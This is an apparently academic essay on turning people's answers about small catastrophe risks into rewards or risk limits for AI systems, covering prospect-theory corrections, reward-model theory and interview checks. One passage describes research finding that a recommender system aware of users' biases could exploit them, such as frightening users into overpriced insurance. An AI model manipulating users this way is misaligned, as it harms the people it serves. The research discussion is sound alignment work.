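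That result supports using one curve for small and moderately large losses. Fehr-Duda and colleagues also read Etchart-Vincent's 2004 data on hypothetical losses as showing no clear effect of stakes, although Etchart-Vincent found more pessimism about large losses at small probabilities. But the students' losses came out of money the experimenters had given them, and the lowest probability was 5 per cent. Even after a 17-fold increase from a few yuan, the losses were far smaller than those from a pandemic.

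The kind of outcome may affect probability weights more than its size does. Van de Kuilen and Wakker's notes describe a study by Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto (2000) that measured the weights with health outcomes instead of money. The weighting curve was higher and more strongly bent than the usual curves for money. If the curve for catastrophes is like the one for health, corrections based on averages from money lotteries will be too small. Nobody has measured the weights with extinction as the outcome, so a designer can't tell whether it is.

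Economists and philosophers disagree about whether the weighting is an error, and the answer may differ from person to person. Suppose B has thought about small chances of extinction and deliberately gives them extra weight, while someone else with the same α misreads the probability. A correction based on the population average treats them alike, even if the average matches both of their curves exactly.

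On present evidence, none of these requirements holds at a probability of 1 in 10,000. At probabilities around 10 per cent, with losses like those in the experiments, the practical requirements come much closer to holding, so an average correction is a reasonable way to estimate a group's median.

### Overruling one person with data from others

Li and colleagues defend average correction with a thought experiment. A client has impaired vision, and one treatment has a 90 per cent chance of restoring it completely. If it fails, the client will be blind. The client is temporarily unconscious, the treatment cannot wait, and the doctor wants only what is best for the client.

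The doctor may have data from 10,000 similar clients. In standard gambles, these clients would on average need a 91 per cent chance of success, which is an argument against treatment. In certainty-equivalent questions about the same condition, the figure is 85 per cent, which is an argument for it. The doctor may also know that the client's own answer to a standard gamble is 91 per cent. Li and colleagues describe what people with different views of paternalism would do under four combinations of this information. Three of those views appear here.

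| What the doctor knows | Anti-paternalist | Weak paternalist | Strong paternalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' standard gambles | Don't treat | Treat | Treat |
| Others' answers to both methods | Treat | Treat | Treat |
| Others' answers to both, and the client's own standard gamble | Don't treat | Treat | Treat |
| Only the client's own standard gamble | Don't treat | Don't treat | Treat |

Li and colleagues would treat in every case. When the two methods disagree, at least one is biased, and research suggests that standard gambles are the more biased method. The possible mistakes also differ in size. If the true figure is 91, treating is wrong by one percentage point, but if it is 85, refusing treatment is wrong by five. Li and colleagues assume only that preferences are transitive and that a higher chance of the better outcome is better, which is a weaker assumption than expected utility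 theory.

An AI designer who uses published averages to correct someone's only standard gamble answer is in the position of a doctor who knows only the client's own answer. The argument for treatment is persuasive because the doctor needs to know only that the true figure is below 90 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 medians correct the client's 91 per cent to 67, so even a client with much milder biases than average would end up below 90. The argument doesn't carry over to the pandemic, where the decision depends on the size of the correction and people's true ratios can differ by a factor of a thousand.

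Li and colleagues' comparison of mistakes also gives the opposite result here. Suppose A and B mind the power cut equally. At a ratio of 69, a system will accept a chance of the pandemic of up to 1 in 69 to prevent a certain power cut. For A, a 1 in 69 chance is as bad as 145 power cuts. If the system instead leaves both answers uncorrected, it will be far too cautious for B, but each refusal leaves B worse off by at most one power cut. When the risk is just under 1 in 69, correcting does more harm than good if more than about one person in 160 is like A. In the studies above, between 14 and 27 per cent of people have near-linear weights. Excessive caution does limited harm in each decision, but the harm could still become large over thousands of decisions.

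Most respondents are conscious and can answer for themselves. Li and colleagues ruled out asking the client because they wanted a case where someone has to decide without the client's answer. A designer who could ask ten more questions but doesn't has a weaker excuse for relying on other people's answers.

Li and colleagues list several objections to paternalism besides the size of the error: people with the power to overrule others may abuse it, people know their own values better than outsiders do, and freedom to choose is valuable in itself, even when someone chooses badly. Supporters of asymmetric paternalism would allow interventions that help people who make mistakes and do little or no harm to those who don't. Average correction fails that test because it harms A the most. Li and colleagues accept that their policy harms a fully rational client, but they think such clients are rare.

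Thoma's (2023) criticism of the correction in *Merely Means Paternalist* applies even if one accepts expected utility as the standard and prospect theory as a good description of choice. Defenders of the correction say that it respects people's ends and improves only the means. Thoma argues that, to justify this claim, they need a reliable measure of what the person values and confidence that their way of pursuing it is better than the person's own.

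Thoma illustrates the problem with someone who values every cookie equally and must choose between 47 cookies for certain and a coin toss for 100 or none. Either choice seems reasonable. Expected utility theory allows both, because a utility function can reflect caution as well as how much someone values each extra cookie. Prospect-theory correction, however, removes the caution and favors the toss for everyone. Because people's attitudes to risk vary widely, Thoma doubts that everyone would be risk-neutral if they stopped making mistakes.

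A defender can point to studies that Thoma also mentions, in which utilities corrected with prospect theory matched people's direct judgements of how much they valued outcomes. This suggests that the correction measures something real. But there are few such studies, and one of the best known used only lotteries with two gains. A match would also show only that the correction measures value properly, not how much risk a person may reasonably take in pursuing it.

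Thoma would instead look for the expected-utility model closest to the person's actual choices. For someone who has answered only one standard gamble, that model gives the uncorrected ratio. With more answers, it gives a compromise. The earlier respondent with Prelec's weights gave two inconsistent answers, which imply ratios of 10,000 and 80,000 under expected utility. A fit that treats proportional errors equally would give about 28,000, while prospect-theory correction gives 69.

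Either figure can misrepresent a person's values, because the closest fit preserves any misunderstanding and correction overrules anyone who meant what they said. Thoma's objection applies to both individual and average correction, but individual correction at least starts from a measurement of the person's own weights. Correcting with an average means attributing other people's weights to that person and treating the result as their own values.

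### Between one average and a full measurement

A designer can sort people into types, which is a middle option between asking each person 60 questions and asking none. Economists used to choose the one model that best fit the data and apply it to everybody, a practice the textbook chapter *Mixture models* calls a horse race. A mixture model instead estimates several models together with the share of people each one describes, and gives every participant a probability of belonging to each type. *Stochastic Expected Utility and Prospect Theory in a Horse Race* first compared two theories and then found two types of people in both a Swiss and a Chinese data set, which is a reason to avoid a single average.

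In Fehr-Duda and colleagues' Beijing data, 73 per cent of participants had inverse-S probability weighting curves, and the rest came close to maximising expected monetary value. Fehr-Duda and colleagues warn that policies based on average parameters may go wrong in markets, where even a minority can determine the outcome. In value learning, the minority matters because each member is a user whose answers the system may distort if it applies average parameters to everyone.

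Suppose 20 per cent of people have an α of 1 and the rest have an α of 0.6. An indifference risk of 1 in 10,000 then means a ratio of 10,000 for the first type and 44 for the second. The weighted average is about 2,000, which is wrong for everyone, so the interviewer should try to find out which type the respondent is. A question about money may help considerably. If value is proportional to money for small sums, the first type will find a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $5 for certain, and the second type will find it as bad as losing about $14.50. A few such questions would identify most people's type, although the clear classifications in Beijing were based on 56 lotteries each.

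Types still hide the differences within them, since people in the larger group distort probabilities to varying degrees. A hierarchical model deals with this by giving each person their own α and assuming that these values come from a common distribution. L'Haridon and Vieider used a model of this kind to estimate the distribution from all their participants at once. A Bayesian analyst can then combine it with one person's answers. If both the distribution and the measurement error are normal, the best estimate of that person's α is

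(τ²·a + s²·m) / (τ² + s²),

where a is the estimate from the person's own answers, s is its standard error, m is the group's mean and τ is the standard deviation between people. Precise answers count for more, and vague ones leave the estimate close to the group's mean.

Suppose m is 0.65, τ is 0.3, and a respondent's own answers give an α of 1. With a standard error of 0.15, the combined estimate is 0.93, and an indifference risk of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a ratio of about 2,700. With a standard error of 0.3, the combined estimate is 0.83 and the ratio is about 500. The combined estimate therefore makes the ratio too low for someone who really does take probabilities at face value, and the error is larger when a short interview leaves a larger standard error. The average should also come from a group that resembles the respondent. A person's country explains nearly a third of the variation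 in α, so pulling a student in Addis Ababa towards an American average would introduce an avoidable error.

The estimate needs a range. In the more precise case, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.13, and moving one standard deviation either way gives ratios from about 350 to 41,000. The analyst has to calculate the ratio separately for each plausible α, because converting only the best estimate repeats the mistake made with A and B. The median is the safest single figure to report, because if α has a normal distribution, a few implausibly high values produce such large ratios that the mean is infinite.

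If someone has answered no questions about probability weighting, the same method gives only the population's median and spread. On l'Haridon and Vieider's figures, the middle 80 per cent of people range from about 12 to tens of millions. Even that range assumes Prelec's formula, so it should also include the results of other weighting curves.

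## Passing the answers to a reward learner

A designer has to turn a respondent's answers into rewards or rules before an AI system can act on them. A respondent who would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of the pandemic to avoid an otherwise certain ten-day power cut has an uncorrected severity ratio of 10,000. Removing probability weighting and loss aversion with the 1992 medians lowers the ratio to 256. The designer has to fit whichever figure they prefer into a learning method that normally uses no risky choices.

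### How choices become rewards

Most reward models learn from pairs of finished outputs, such as two replies from a chatbot. A person picks the better reply, and the learner looks for scores that would make the recorded picks likely. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[r(A) − r(B)])),

where r is the reward and β sets how reliably people pick the option with the higher reward. With β at 1, people choose between equal rewards at random, pick an option that is 1 unit better 73 per cent of the time, and pick one that is 2.2 units better 90 per cent of the time. As Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues explain in *KTO* (2024), training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of −ln P over the recorded choices. A pick that the scores made 90 per cent likely adds 0.11 to the sum, and one that they made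 10 per cent likely adds 2.3.

The gap between two scores therefore depends on how consistently people prefer one output, which can be very different from how much better they think it is. Suppose 1,000 people compare the outcomes in the running example, and 999 prefer ordinary life to the power cut and 999 prefer the power cut to the pandemic. With β at 1, both gaps are 6.9, so ordinary life, the power cut and the pandemic get rewards of 0, −6.9 and −13.8, and the severity ratio is 2. An agent that maximised expected reward would accept any chance of the pandemic below one half to avoid the power cut.

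Asking more people the same questions would not help, because both options in each pair are certain, so nobody reveals what chance of the pandemic they would accept. Robot learning has the same gap. Tung and colleagues note that the usual questions show people two fixed courses of events, although a real robot's action can have many outcomes. A rater who compares two plans with stated risks is choosing between lotteries, but the learner can use that choice only if it has the probabilities as well as the text.

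Laidlaw and Russell (2021) proved a version of this point in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. In their model, a person acts once the probability that action is needed reaches a threshold t, and an observer tries to work out t from the person's decisions. If every case is clear-cut, the observer cannot work out t, however many decisions they see. For example, a decision about whether to quarantine a traveller with some symptoms of a dangerous disease and no test result distinguishes people who care most about freedom from people who care most about public health, but neither group would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test.

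The model fits the running example if a ten-day power cut would certainly stop a pandemic that may or may not be coming. Officials who order the power cut whenever the chance of the pandemic is at least t have a severity ratio of 1/t. Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer can estimate t to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, from

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (d·ε)

decisions, where d is the density of cases with probabilities near t. Suppose t is 1 in 10,000, and the observer wants to be 95 per cent sure that the ratio is between about 6,700 and 20,000. If the officials' cases have probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, this takes about 74,000 decisions. If all the probabilities are below 1 in 1,000, it takes 74.

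This is a good argument for asking about small risks directly, since officials rarely face such decisions. It doesn't solve probability weighting, because Laidlaw and Russell assume that people maximise expected utility and leave prospect theory to later work. They allow for some mistakes, such as when a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. But officials with a true ratio of 69 and Prelec's weights would also act at 1 in 10,000, so the method would infer a ratio of 10,000.

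### Three uses of one answer

A designer can add lotteries to the Bradley–Terry model by replacing each option's reward with its expected reward. A standard gamble then sets the pandemic's reward relative to the power cut's. If ordinary life is 0 and the power cut is −1, the pandemic's reward is −10,000 if the designer treats the answer as a raw utility, or −256 if they correct it. They can also treat the answer as a limit on acceptable risk and forbid any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the pandemic.

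| Use of the answer | Highest risk accepted to prevent a certain power cut | Highest risk accepted to prevent a 1% chance of a power cut | Chance of the pandemic after 1,000 actions at the risk in the second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw utility | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10% |
| Corrected utility | 1 in 256 | 1 in 25,600 | 98% |
| Limit on risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |

The raw utility reproduces the respondent's choice, but it may get their other choices wrong. For example, if the power cut has only a 50% chance of happening, the raw utility allows about eight times the risk that a respondent with Prelec's weights would accept.

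The corrected utility does not even reproduce the respondent's original choice. They refused every risk above 1 in 10,000, but an agent using this utility will accept risks of up to 1 in 256, about 39 times as high. If the 1992 medians describe this respondent and the distortion is a mistake, the agent is right to depart from their answer. If the respondent takes probabilities at face value, each 1 in 256 risk is as bad for them as 39 power cuts. They would also have no easy way to notice the problem, since most of these risks would pass without incident.

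Using a limit doesn't require a theory of how people weight probabilities, which is a major advantage over a corrected utility. But a limit omits the benefit for which the respondent accepted the risk. An agent with only this limit could run a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing everyone to save its user a minute. It would also refuse a 1.1 in 10,000 risk to prevent a hundred power cuts, even though the raw ratio would allow a risk of 1 in 100.

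The designer can combine a limit with a utility and have the agent obey whichever is stricter. With the corrected ratio, the agent would accept a risk of 1 in 25,600 to prevent a 1 per cent chance of the power cut, but never more than 1 in 10,000 for any benefit. This seems better than using the corrected ratio alone, because an error in the weighting curve cannot raise the risk of a single action above what the respondent said they would accept. The combination still permits far more risk than the raw ratio does when the benefit is small.

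### The same small risk, many times

The respondent named an acceptable risk for one choice, but an AI system may make thousands. If it takes a 1 in 10,000 risk 10,000 times, the chance that the pandemic happens at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63,

or about 63 per cent. Each action stays within the limit, and the total is one that almost nobody would accept.

An agent with the raw utility reaches the same 63 per cent if it takes the respondent's trade 10,000 times. By then it has prevented 10,000 ten-day power cuts, or about 274 years of power cuts in total, so the users have at least received something in return, which a limit per action does not guarantee. With the corrected ratio, the agent reaches 63 per cent after 256 trades, having prevented seven years of power cuts.

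The obvious remedy is to limit the total risk. If the respondent's limit of 1 in 10,000 has to cover 10,000 actions, each can carry a risk of about 1 in 100 million. The system keeps a running total of the risk it has taken and asks a person before exceeding the limit. Copies of the system have to share this limit, because risks add up across copies just as they do across one copy's actions.

No system can reliably estimate risks as small as 1 in 100 million. If a system mistakes a fatal action for a safe one only once in a million actions, that error rate alone is a hundred times the allowed risk. A total limit on risk is therefore more useful for ruling out whole kinds of action, such as experiments with dangerous viruses, than for approving individual actions.

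The interviewer also has to ask about the total risk. Someone who accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk once has not said what they would accept over ten years, and Perfors and Van Dam's points game suggests that they may not work out the total themselves. A better question states the chance of the pandemic over the whole period and everything the system would achieve in return.

### Behaviour without a theory of mistakes

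A learner that sees only people's behaviour cannot avoid the choice between 10,000 and 256 by working out their values and biases together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough to determine both. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases.

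Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. The respondent's answer of 1 in 10,000 fits a ratio of 10,000 with no distortion, a ratio of 256 with the 1992 medians, or a ratio of 32 with Prelec's curve and the same loss aversion. It also fits a respondent who wants the pandemic and always chooses the opposite of what they want. Even a learner that knew exactly what the person would do in every situation could not tell which of these was true. Whatever policy it chose, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

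Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that three absurd ones are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply produces their behaviour.
- The person is fully rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
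- The person is fully anti-rational and hates everything they do.

A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it appears. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity is not enough to determine even whether the pandemic is good or bad.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about people's values or rationality that no observation can supply. Some are easy to accept, such as that people don't want a pandemic to kill everyone. It is much harder to accept that probability weighting is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problems, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments.

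They also ask whether anyone can measure a bias in one individual rather than in a sample. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects what they will pay for chocolate or wine. The trade-off method and the halving questions do measure one person's probability weighting, but only if that person's choices have the structure that prospect theory assumes. An interview therefore makes the necessary assumptions more plausible without removing the need for them.

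### How wrong the model of people can be

A learner has to assume some model of people, so it matters how much a small error in that model distorts the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found both a bad case and a good one. In the bad case, a person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but the small differences fall on the very actions in the data. The inferred reward can then be very far from the true one, however small the differences are. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

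Their good case requires an assumption called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that raising an option's reward never makes people turn away from it and that choices respond to every part of the reward. The average squared error in the inferred reward is then at most

(2/κ)·D,

where D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's actual behaviour and κ measures how sharply choices respond to rewards. A better model of people then guarantees a smaller maximum error. Hong and colleagues' experiments, which included the computer game Lunar Lander and data from human players, also found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

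Rare catastrophes do not meet this assumption. Most choices in a training set have nothing to do with a pandemic, so changing the pandemic's reward does not affect them. For those choices, κ is zero in the direction of that reward, and the guarantee does not hold. The model could predict almost every choice correctly and still be wrong about the pandemic's reward by a factor of a thousand.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single true reward function and compare reward functions by their numerical values. Doubling every reward changes these values without changing any decision. Two reward functions with values close to zero can also look similar but lead to opposite actions. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only when two reward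 functions rank all policies in the same order.

Using that distance, they prove that the standard models of human behaviour cannot guarantee a good result if the learner is even slightly wrong about the probabilities people face or how much people discount the future. A learner that ignores probability weighting makes a similar mistake, because it assumes that a person acted on a chance of 1 in 10,000 when the person acted on a different number. The standard models do tolerate a wrong value of β. Skalse and Abate had shown this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where they worked out exactly which errors each model can tolerate.

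The theorem describes what can go wrong for some reward function, and the danger comes from allowing very complicated ones. These can contain large bonuses and penalties that cancel out under one set of probabilities but not under another. In the running example, the only unknown is the severity ratio, and a 1 per cent error in the probability changes that ratio by only 1 per cent. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results. For catastrophes, that is a reason to set a few rewards by direct questions instead of learning them with a large network trained on everyday choices.

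*Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, provides the best evidence for population averages. In their simulations, a learner did very badly if it assumed that biased people, such as those who look only a few steps ahead, were rational apart from random errors. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better. A population-average correction likewise assumes the right kind of bias but the wrong strength.

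The result applies well to people who distort probabilities. Respondent B in the earlier comparison greatly overweights small chances. The average correction gives a ratio for B that is ten times too high, but the uncorrected ratio is about 1,400 times too high. Respondent A takes probabilities at face value, so the average correction adjusts for a bias that A doesn't have. Knowing the type of bias therefore helps only if the designer also knows which respondents have it.

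### Learners that allow for bias

Researchers have used parts of prospect theory to train language models, though for a different purpose. Ethayarajh and colleagues' KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) learns from ratings of single replies as good or bad. They kept the idea that people judge gains and losses from a reference point, but left out probability weighting because people never see the full range of replies a model could give.

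*Humanline*, a later method by Sijia Liu, Niklas Muennighoff and Kawin Ethayarajh, restores the probability weighting. It applies to the model's probabilities of producing particular words, and limits how far they can move from those of a regularly updated reference model. Models trained this way on stored data followed instructions as well as models trained on fresh data, and training was more than six times faster. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* reports that the Chinese coding model GLM-5 used a related approach.

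This success is not evidence about how to treat a small chance of a pandemic. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh assume that people distort the probabilities of words in the same way as the probabilities of winning money, and they build in the distortion to get better replies, whereas a designer who corrects a severity ratio wants to remove it. But they also ask whether the weighting parameter should differ from person to person, and the same question applies to a population-average correction.

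Tung and colleagues' experiment with a robot among pedestrians is closer to the problem. They simulated the pedestrians' movements 50 times for each of the robot's seven possible actions in each scene, and recorded features such as the number of collisions to produce the risks that users compared. Each of their two learners did better with simulated users who chose in the way it assumed, and the prospect-theory learner kept its advantage when users had stronger distortions than the 1992 medians.

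With 50 simulations, the recorded chance of a collision is either zero or at least 2 per cent, so the experiment does not cover the probabilities where weighting curves disagree most. Tung and colleagues also scored the learners by how much worse their chosen actions were than the user's own choices. A learner that got both the rewards and the probability weights wrong could still score well if the two errors cancelled out. All the users were simulated, so the experiment does not show whether prospect theory is the right model for the people a robot would meet.

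Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to reduce the influence of biased answers without modelling each bias. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a person's pick reflects a bias. The learner then uses a separate β for each comparison:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how abruptly it falls. A pick that looks sound counts almost fully, and one that looks biased counts for little.

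They tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. To imitate biased raters, they marked the biased answer as the better one three times out of four. A model trained on these labels with a fixed β gave the right answer only about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent for the original model and 67.6 per cent for a model trained with the adjusted β. The improvement depended on how often the judge recognised the bias. Accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with the fixed β for the 21 biases it recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but hardly changed for the four it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time.

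The method suits questions with a right answer. Nobody can reasonably claim, for example, that a woman is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. But there is no right answer to compare an indifference risk of 1 in 10,000 with, and the judge would see the same words from respondents A and B.

Changing β also cannot correct a severity ratio. In the Bradley–Terry model, people are indifferent when two options have equal rewards, whatever the value of β. If the learner gives less weight to every answer of 1 in 10,000, it will still infer a ratio of 10,000, only with less confidence. Horter and colleagues' method could help discount respondents who misunderstood the question if the judge has access to their comprehension checks, but it would not help with a distortion that nearly everyone shares.

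### When people ignore the risk

Correcting for overweighting makes matters worse if people have ignored the risk. In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) study rare disasters that people treat as impossible and consider less bad than they are. Lee and colleagues argue that such disasters can happen even in an unchanging world because people misperceive it, although researchers often blame them on a changing one.

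Lee and colleagues use a model to compare the real world with the world as a person perceives it. If each action has a known reward and there is only one step, the distortions do not change the best action, because they leave the rewards in the same order. With three possible states and two steps, distorted probabilities alone can change which action is best. Lee and colleagues also prove that experience does not always correct the error. As the person gathers more data, their estimates approach the perceived world, but under certain conditions the gap between the perceived and real worlds stays above a fixed minimum. This minimum is larger when people understate the disaster more and when the disasters they ignore are more likely.

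The paper has no experiment, and its main example is weak. Lee and colleagues point out that in the 72 hours before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, only investors' perception of it changed. But a bank depends on its investors' confidence, so a change in their perception also changes the bank's situation. The theorems still identify a real danger for reward learning. People who never think about pandemics behave as if pandemics were harmless, and a learner that assumes their behaviour reflects their preferences will give pandemics a reward close to zero. More data from the same people will make the learner more confident in that estimate.

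Correcting for overweighting would then move the ratio in the wrong direction. The earlier respondent who ignores every chance below 1 in 1,000 has a raw ratio of 1,000, even if they consider the pandemic a million times as bad as the power cut. Correcting with the 1992 medians reduces that ratio to about 53. An interviewer should check for such a threshold before applying any correction.

### Doing without a theory of bias

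Some alignment researchers doubt that any descriptive theory of bias, even an improved version of prospect theory, will ever capture human inconsistency well enough for an AI system to rely on it. People sometimes give different answers to the same question on different days, and no weighting curve explains that. These researchers think a designer should assume only that people can answer questions, and look for a standard of good behaviour that works even if the answers conflict.

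The evidence on small probabilities gives this view a good deal of support, because two curves that fit the same data can turn one answer into ratios of 256 and 32. But a designer still has to decide which answer to follow when a respondent's answers conflict. If people can be inconsistent in any way, almost every action goes against some answer they have given. Following the most consistent preferences doesn't solve this. If someone chooses tea over coffee every morning but wavers for months over whether to look after an ageing parent, the Bradley–Terry model would assign a larger reward gap to the choice of drink than to the decision about the parent.

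Of the ways to use a respondent's answer, setting a limit on total risk relies least on a theory of bias. The designer has to assume that the respondent understood the risk and meant what they said, but doesn't need to know how much weight they gave the risk. However, the limit cannot rank two actions that both respect it, so the system still needs some severity ratio for its ordinary decisions.

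Designers who measure biases may want to keep the results from the system. Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, summarises his paper with Rebecca Gorman, which studied a simulated recommendation system given different amounts of information about its users. They concluded that a system is more dangerous with information about people's irrationalities than with information about their values, because it can exploit the irrationalities without giving people anything they want. For example, a system with data on how strongly each user overweights small chances could identify which users it could frighten into buying overpriced insurance. The researchers who correct the answers could keep each person's α to themselves and give the system only the resulting range of severity ratios and the limit on total risk.

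## Checking the result against other evidence

Before an AI system uses a severity ratio or a limit on total risk, a designer can check the answers it is based on. The simplest checks add a question or two to the interview. Others need real money, a different kind of question or outside figures, such as what governments pay to prevent disasters.

### Checks inside the interview

The simplest check is a choice with a dominated option, which is worse than its alternative in at least one respect and better in none. An interviewer could offer a 1 in 10,000 chance of the pandemic, or the same chance of the pandemic plus a certain ten-day power cut. Anyone who picks the second option has misread the question or wasn't paying attention. Few people fail checks this easy, so passing one shows little. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave 212 people lists of ten choices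 between a safer and a riskier lottery, and the last row of each list offered two certain sums. Only two people ever took the smaller sum, both when the money was hypothetical. A choice between a 1 in 10,000 chance and a 5 in 100,000 chance of the pandemic is harder, because it also tests whether respondents can compare the probabilities.

A price list provides a similar check without extra questions. Someone who refuses a 1 in 10,000 chance of the pandemic but accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance on another row has contradicted themselves. In Holt and Laury's first list, 28 people switched back to the safer lottery after choosing the riskier one, compared with only 14 in the last list.

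The next check is to repeat a question. *Individual Risk Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009) cites evidence that people no longer remember their first answer after about 20 minutes of other questions. The check fails if the two answers differ enough to lead to different decisions. When Holt and Laury repeated their first list at the end of a session, almost half of the people who had played for high stakes in between made the same number of safe choices, and very few moved by more than one row. Each row of that list changed the probability by only ten percentage points. Moving one row matters more in a list where the chance of the pandemic falls by a factor of ten from row to row, because it changes the severity ratio tenfold.

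Asking in two formats takes more work, since the interviewer has to find a second point of indifference. Random error can make the two answers differ even when preferences are stable, so a difference alone doesn't show failure. Suppose everyone in a group has an indifference risk of 1 in 10,000 and would therefore accept a risk of 1 in 20,000. About 84 per cent will seem to accept it in a format where answers are typically off by a factor of two, but only 62 per cent will in a format where they are typically off by a factor of ten. If errors are equally likely in both directions, a better sign of failure is that most people accept the risk in one format and most refuse it in the other.

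*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) develops this idea by comparing choices between a lottery and a sure sum with direct valuations of the lottery. It tests whether stable preferences plus noise could produce both results, instead of requiring the results to be equal. Data on how many people preferred the lottery in each format were largely consistent with stable preferences, but richer data from the same experiments were not. An interviewer who compares only two percentages may therefore miss a real inconsistency.

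### Doubling the lesser loss

If the lesser loss becomes twice as bad, the indifference risk should also double. A 20-day power cut may not be twice as bad as a ten-day one, so two ten-day cuts several years apart are a better choice, provided the respondent agrees that the second would be as bad as the first. The table shows how someone who first stopped at 1 in 10,000 would answer.

| How the respondent treats small chances | Indifference risk for twice the loss |
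|---|---|
| At face value | 1 in 5,000 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses | about 1 in 3,700 |
| Prelec's curve, α = 0.65 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Accepts anything below a fixed threshold | 1 in 10,000 |

An unchanged answer is the clearest failure and suggests that the respondent has a threshold or has named a number that merely sounds small. An answer well above 1 in 5,000 points to probability weighting. Loss aversion has almost no effect on this test, because it changes both answers by about the same factor. Like the earlier coin-toss question, the test misses anyone who overweights every tiny chance by the same factor.

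A longer check compares the power cut with the pandemic in two steps, using an earthquake that kills a million people as the intermediate outcome. Multiplying the indifference risks from the two steps should give the indifference risk from the direct question. Oliver reports that most health studies using this kind of check found a mismatch when they replaced the worst outcome with a milder one, as this check does, but not when they replaced the best outcome. The chained answers made the milder health states look better than the direct answers did, which corresponds here to a higher severity ratio for the pandemic.

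The direction of the mismatch helps identify the bias behind it. If loss aversion inflates the ratio in every standard gamble, two links inflate it twice, so the chained ratio is higher than the direct one. The usual kind of probability weighting makes the direct ratio higher instead. If both links have an indifference point of 1 in 100, a respondent with Prelec's weights will be indifferent at about 1 in 645,000 in the direct question, so the direct ratio is about 65 times the chained one. Oliver (2005), in *Testing the internal consistency of the lottery equivalents method using health outcomes*, found that lottery equivalents, which avoid sure outcomes, also partly fail the test.

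### Hypothetical and real choices

Even consistent answers may not predict what people would do if the outcomes were real. Researchers can't test this with a pandemic, but Holt and Laury tested it with money by giving people a list of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. In the first row, the safer lottery gave a 10 per cent chance of $2.00 and otherwise $1.60, while the riskier one gave a 10 per cent chance of $3.85 and otherwise $0.10. The chance of the larger prize in each lottery rose by ten percentage points per row. Someone who cared only about the average payment would choose the safer lottery four times before switching. Holt and Laury then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90, sometimes hypothetically and sometimes paying people in cash.

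| Size of the prizes | Average safe choices, hypothetical | Average safe choices, real money |
|---|---|---|
| Basic list | – | 5.2 |
| 20 times | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People became more cautious as real prizes grew, but hardly changed when the prizes were imaginary. Of the 93 people who chose between lotteries with both real and imaginary prizes at 20 times the basic amounts, 44 made more safe choices with real money, 42 made the same number and 7 made fewer. At 90 times, the riskier lottery could pay as little as $9, while the safer one paid at least $144. Six of the 18 people who faced these prizes chose the safer lottery whenever the riskier one had any chance of paying $9.

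Critics pointed out that the real high-stakes list always came after the others, so practice might explain part of the change. In a follow-up subtitled *New Data without Order Effects*, Holt and Laury gave each of 168 students only one version. Multiplying real prizes by 20 raised the average from 5.7 to 6.7 safe choices, while multiplying hypothetical prizes by 20 raised it from 5.6 to 5.7. The order therefore doesn't explain the scale effect. Real and hypothetical answers were almost the same for the basic list, and later studies with ordinary stakes have often found little difference, so paying respondents a few dollars probably isn't worth the cost.

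Choices about catastrophes involve losses, and the gap between hypothetical and real choices is different for losses than for gains. In a related experiment by Laury and Holt, more than half of the people who were cautious about hypothetical gains gambled on hypothetical losses. With real cash, the most common pattern was caution about both, although most people were close to neutral about losses. If the same holds for catastrophes, people answering hypothetical questions accept more risk than they would in reality, and their stated severity ratios are too low. Correcting for probability weighting usually lowers the ratios further, which would add to this error. But the largest prize in these experiments was $346.50, a tiny stake compared with the end of humanity, and no nonzero probability in the lists was below 10 per cent.

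### What people report about themselves

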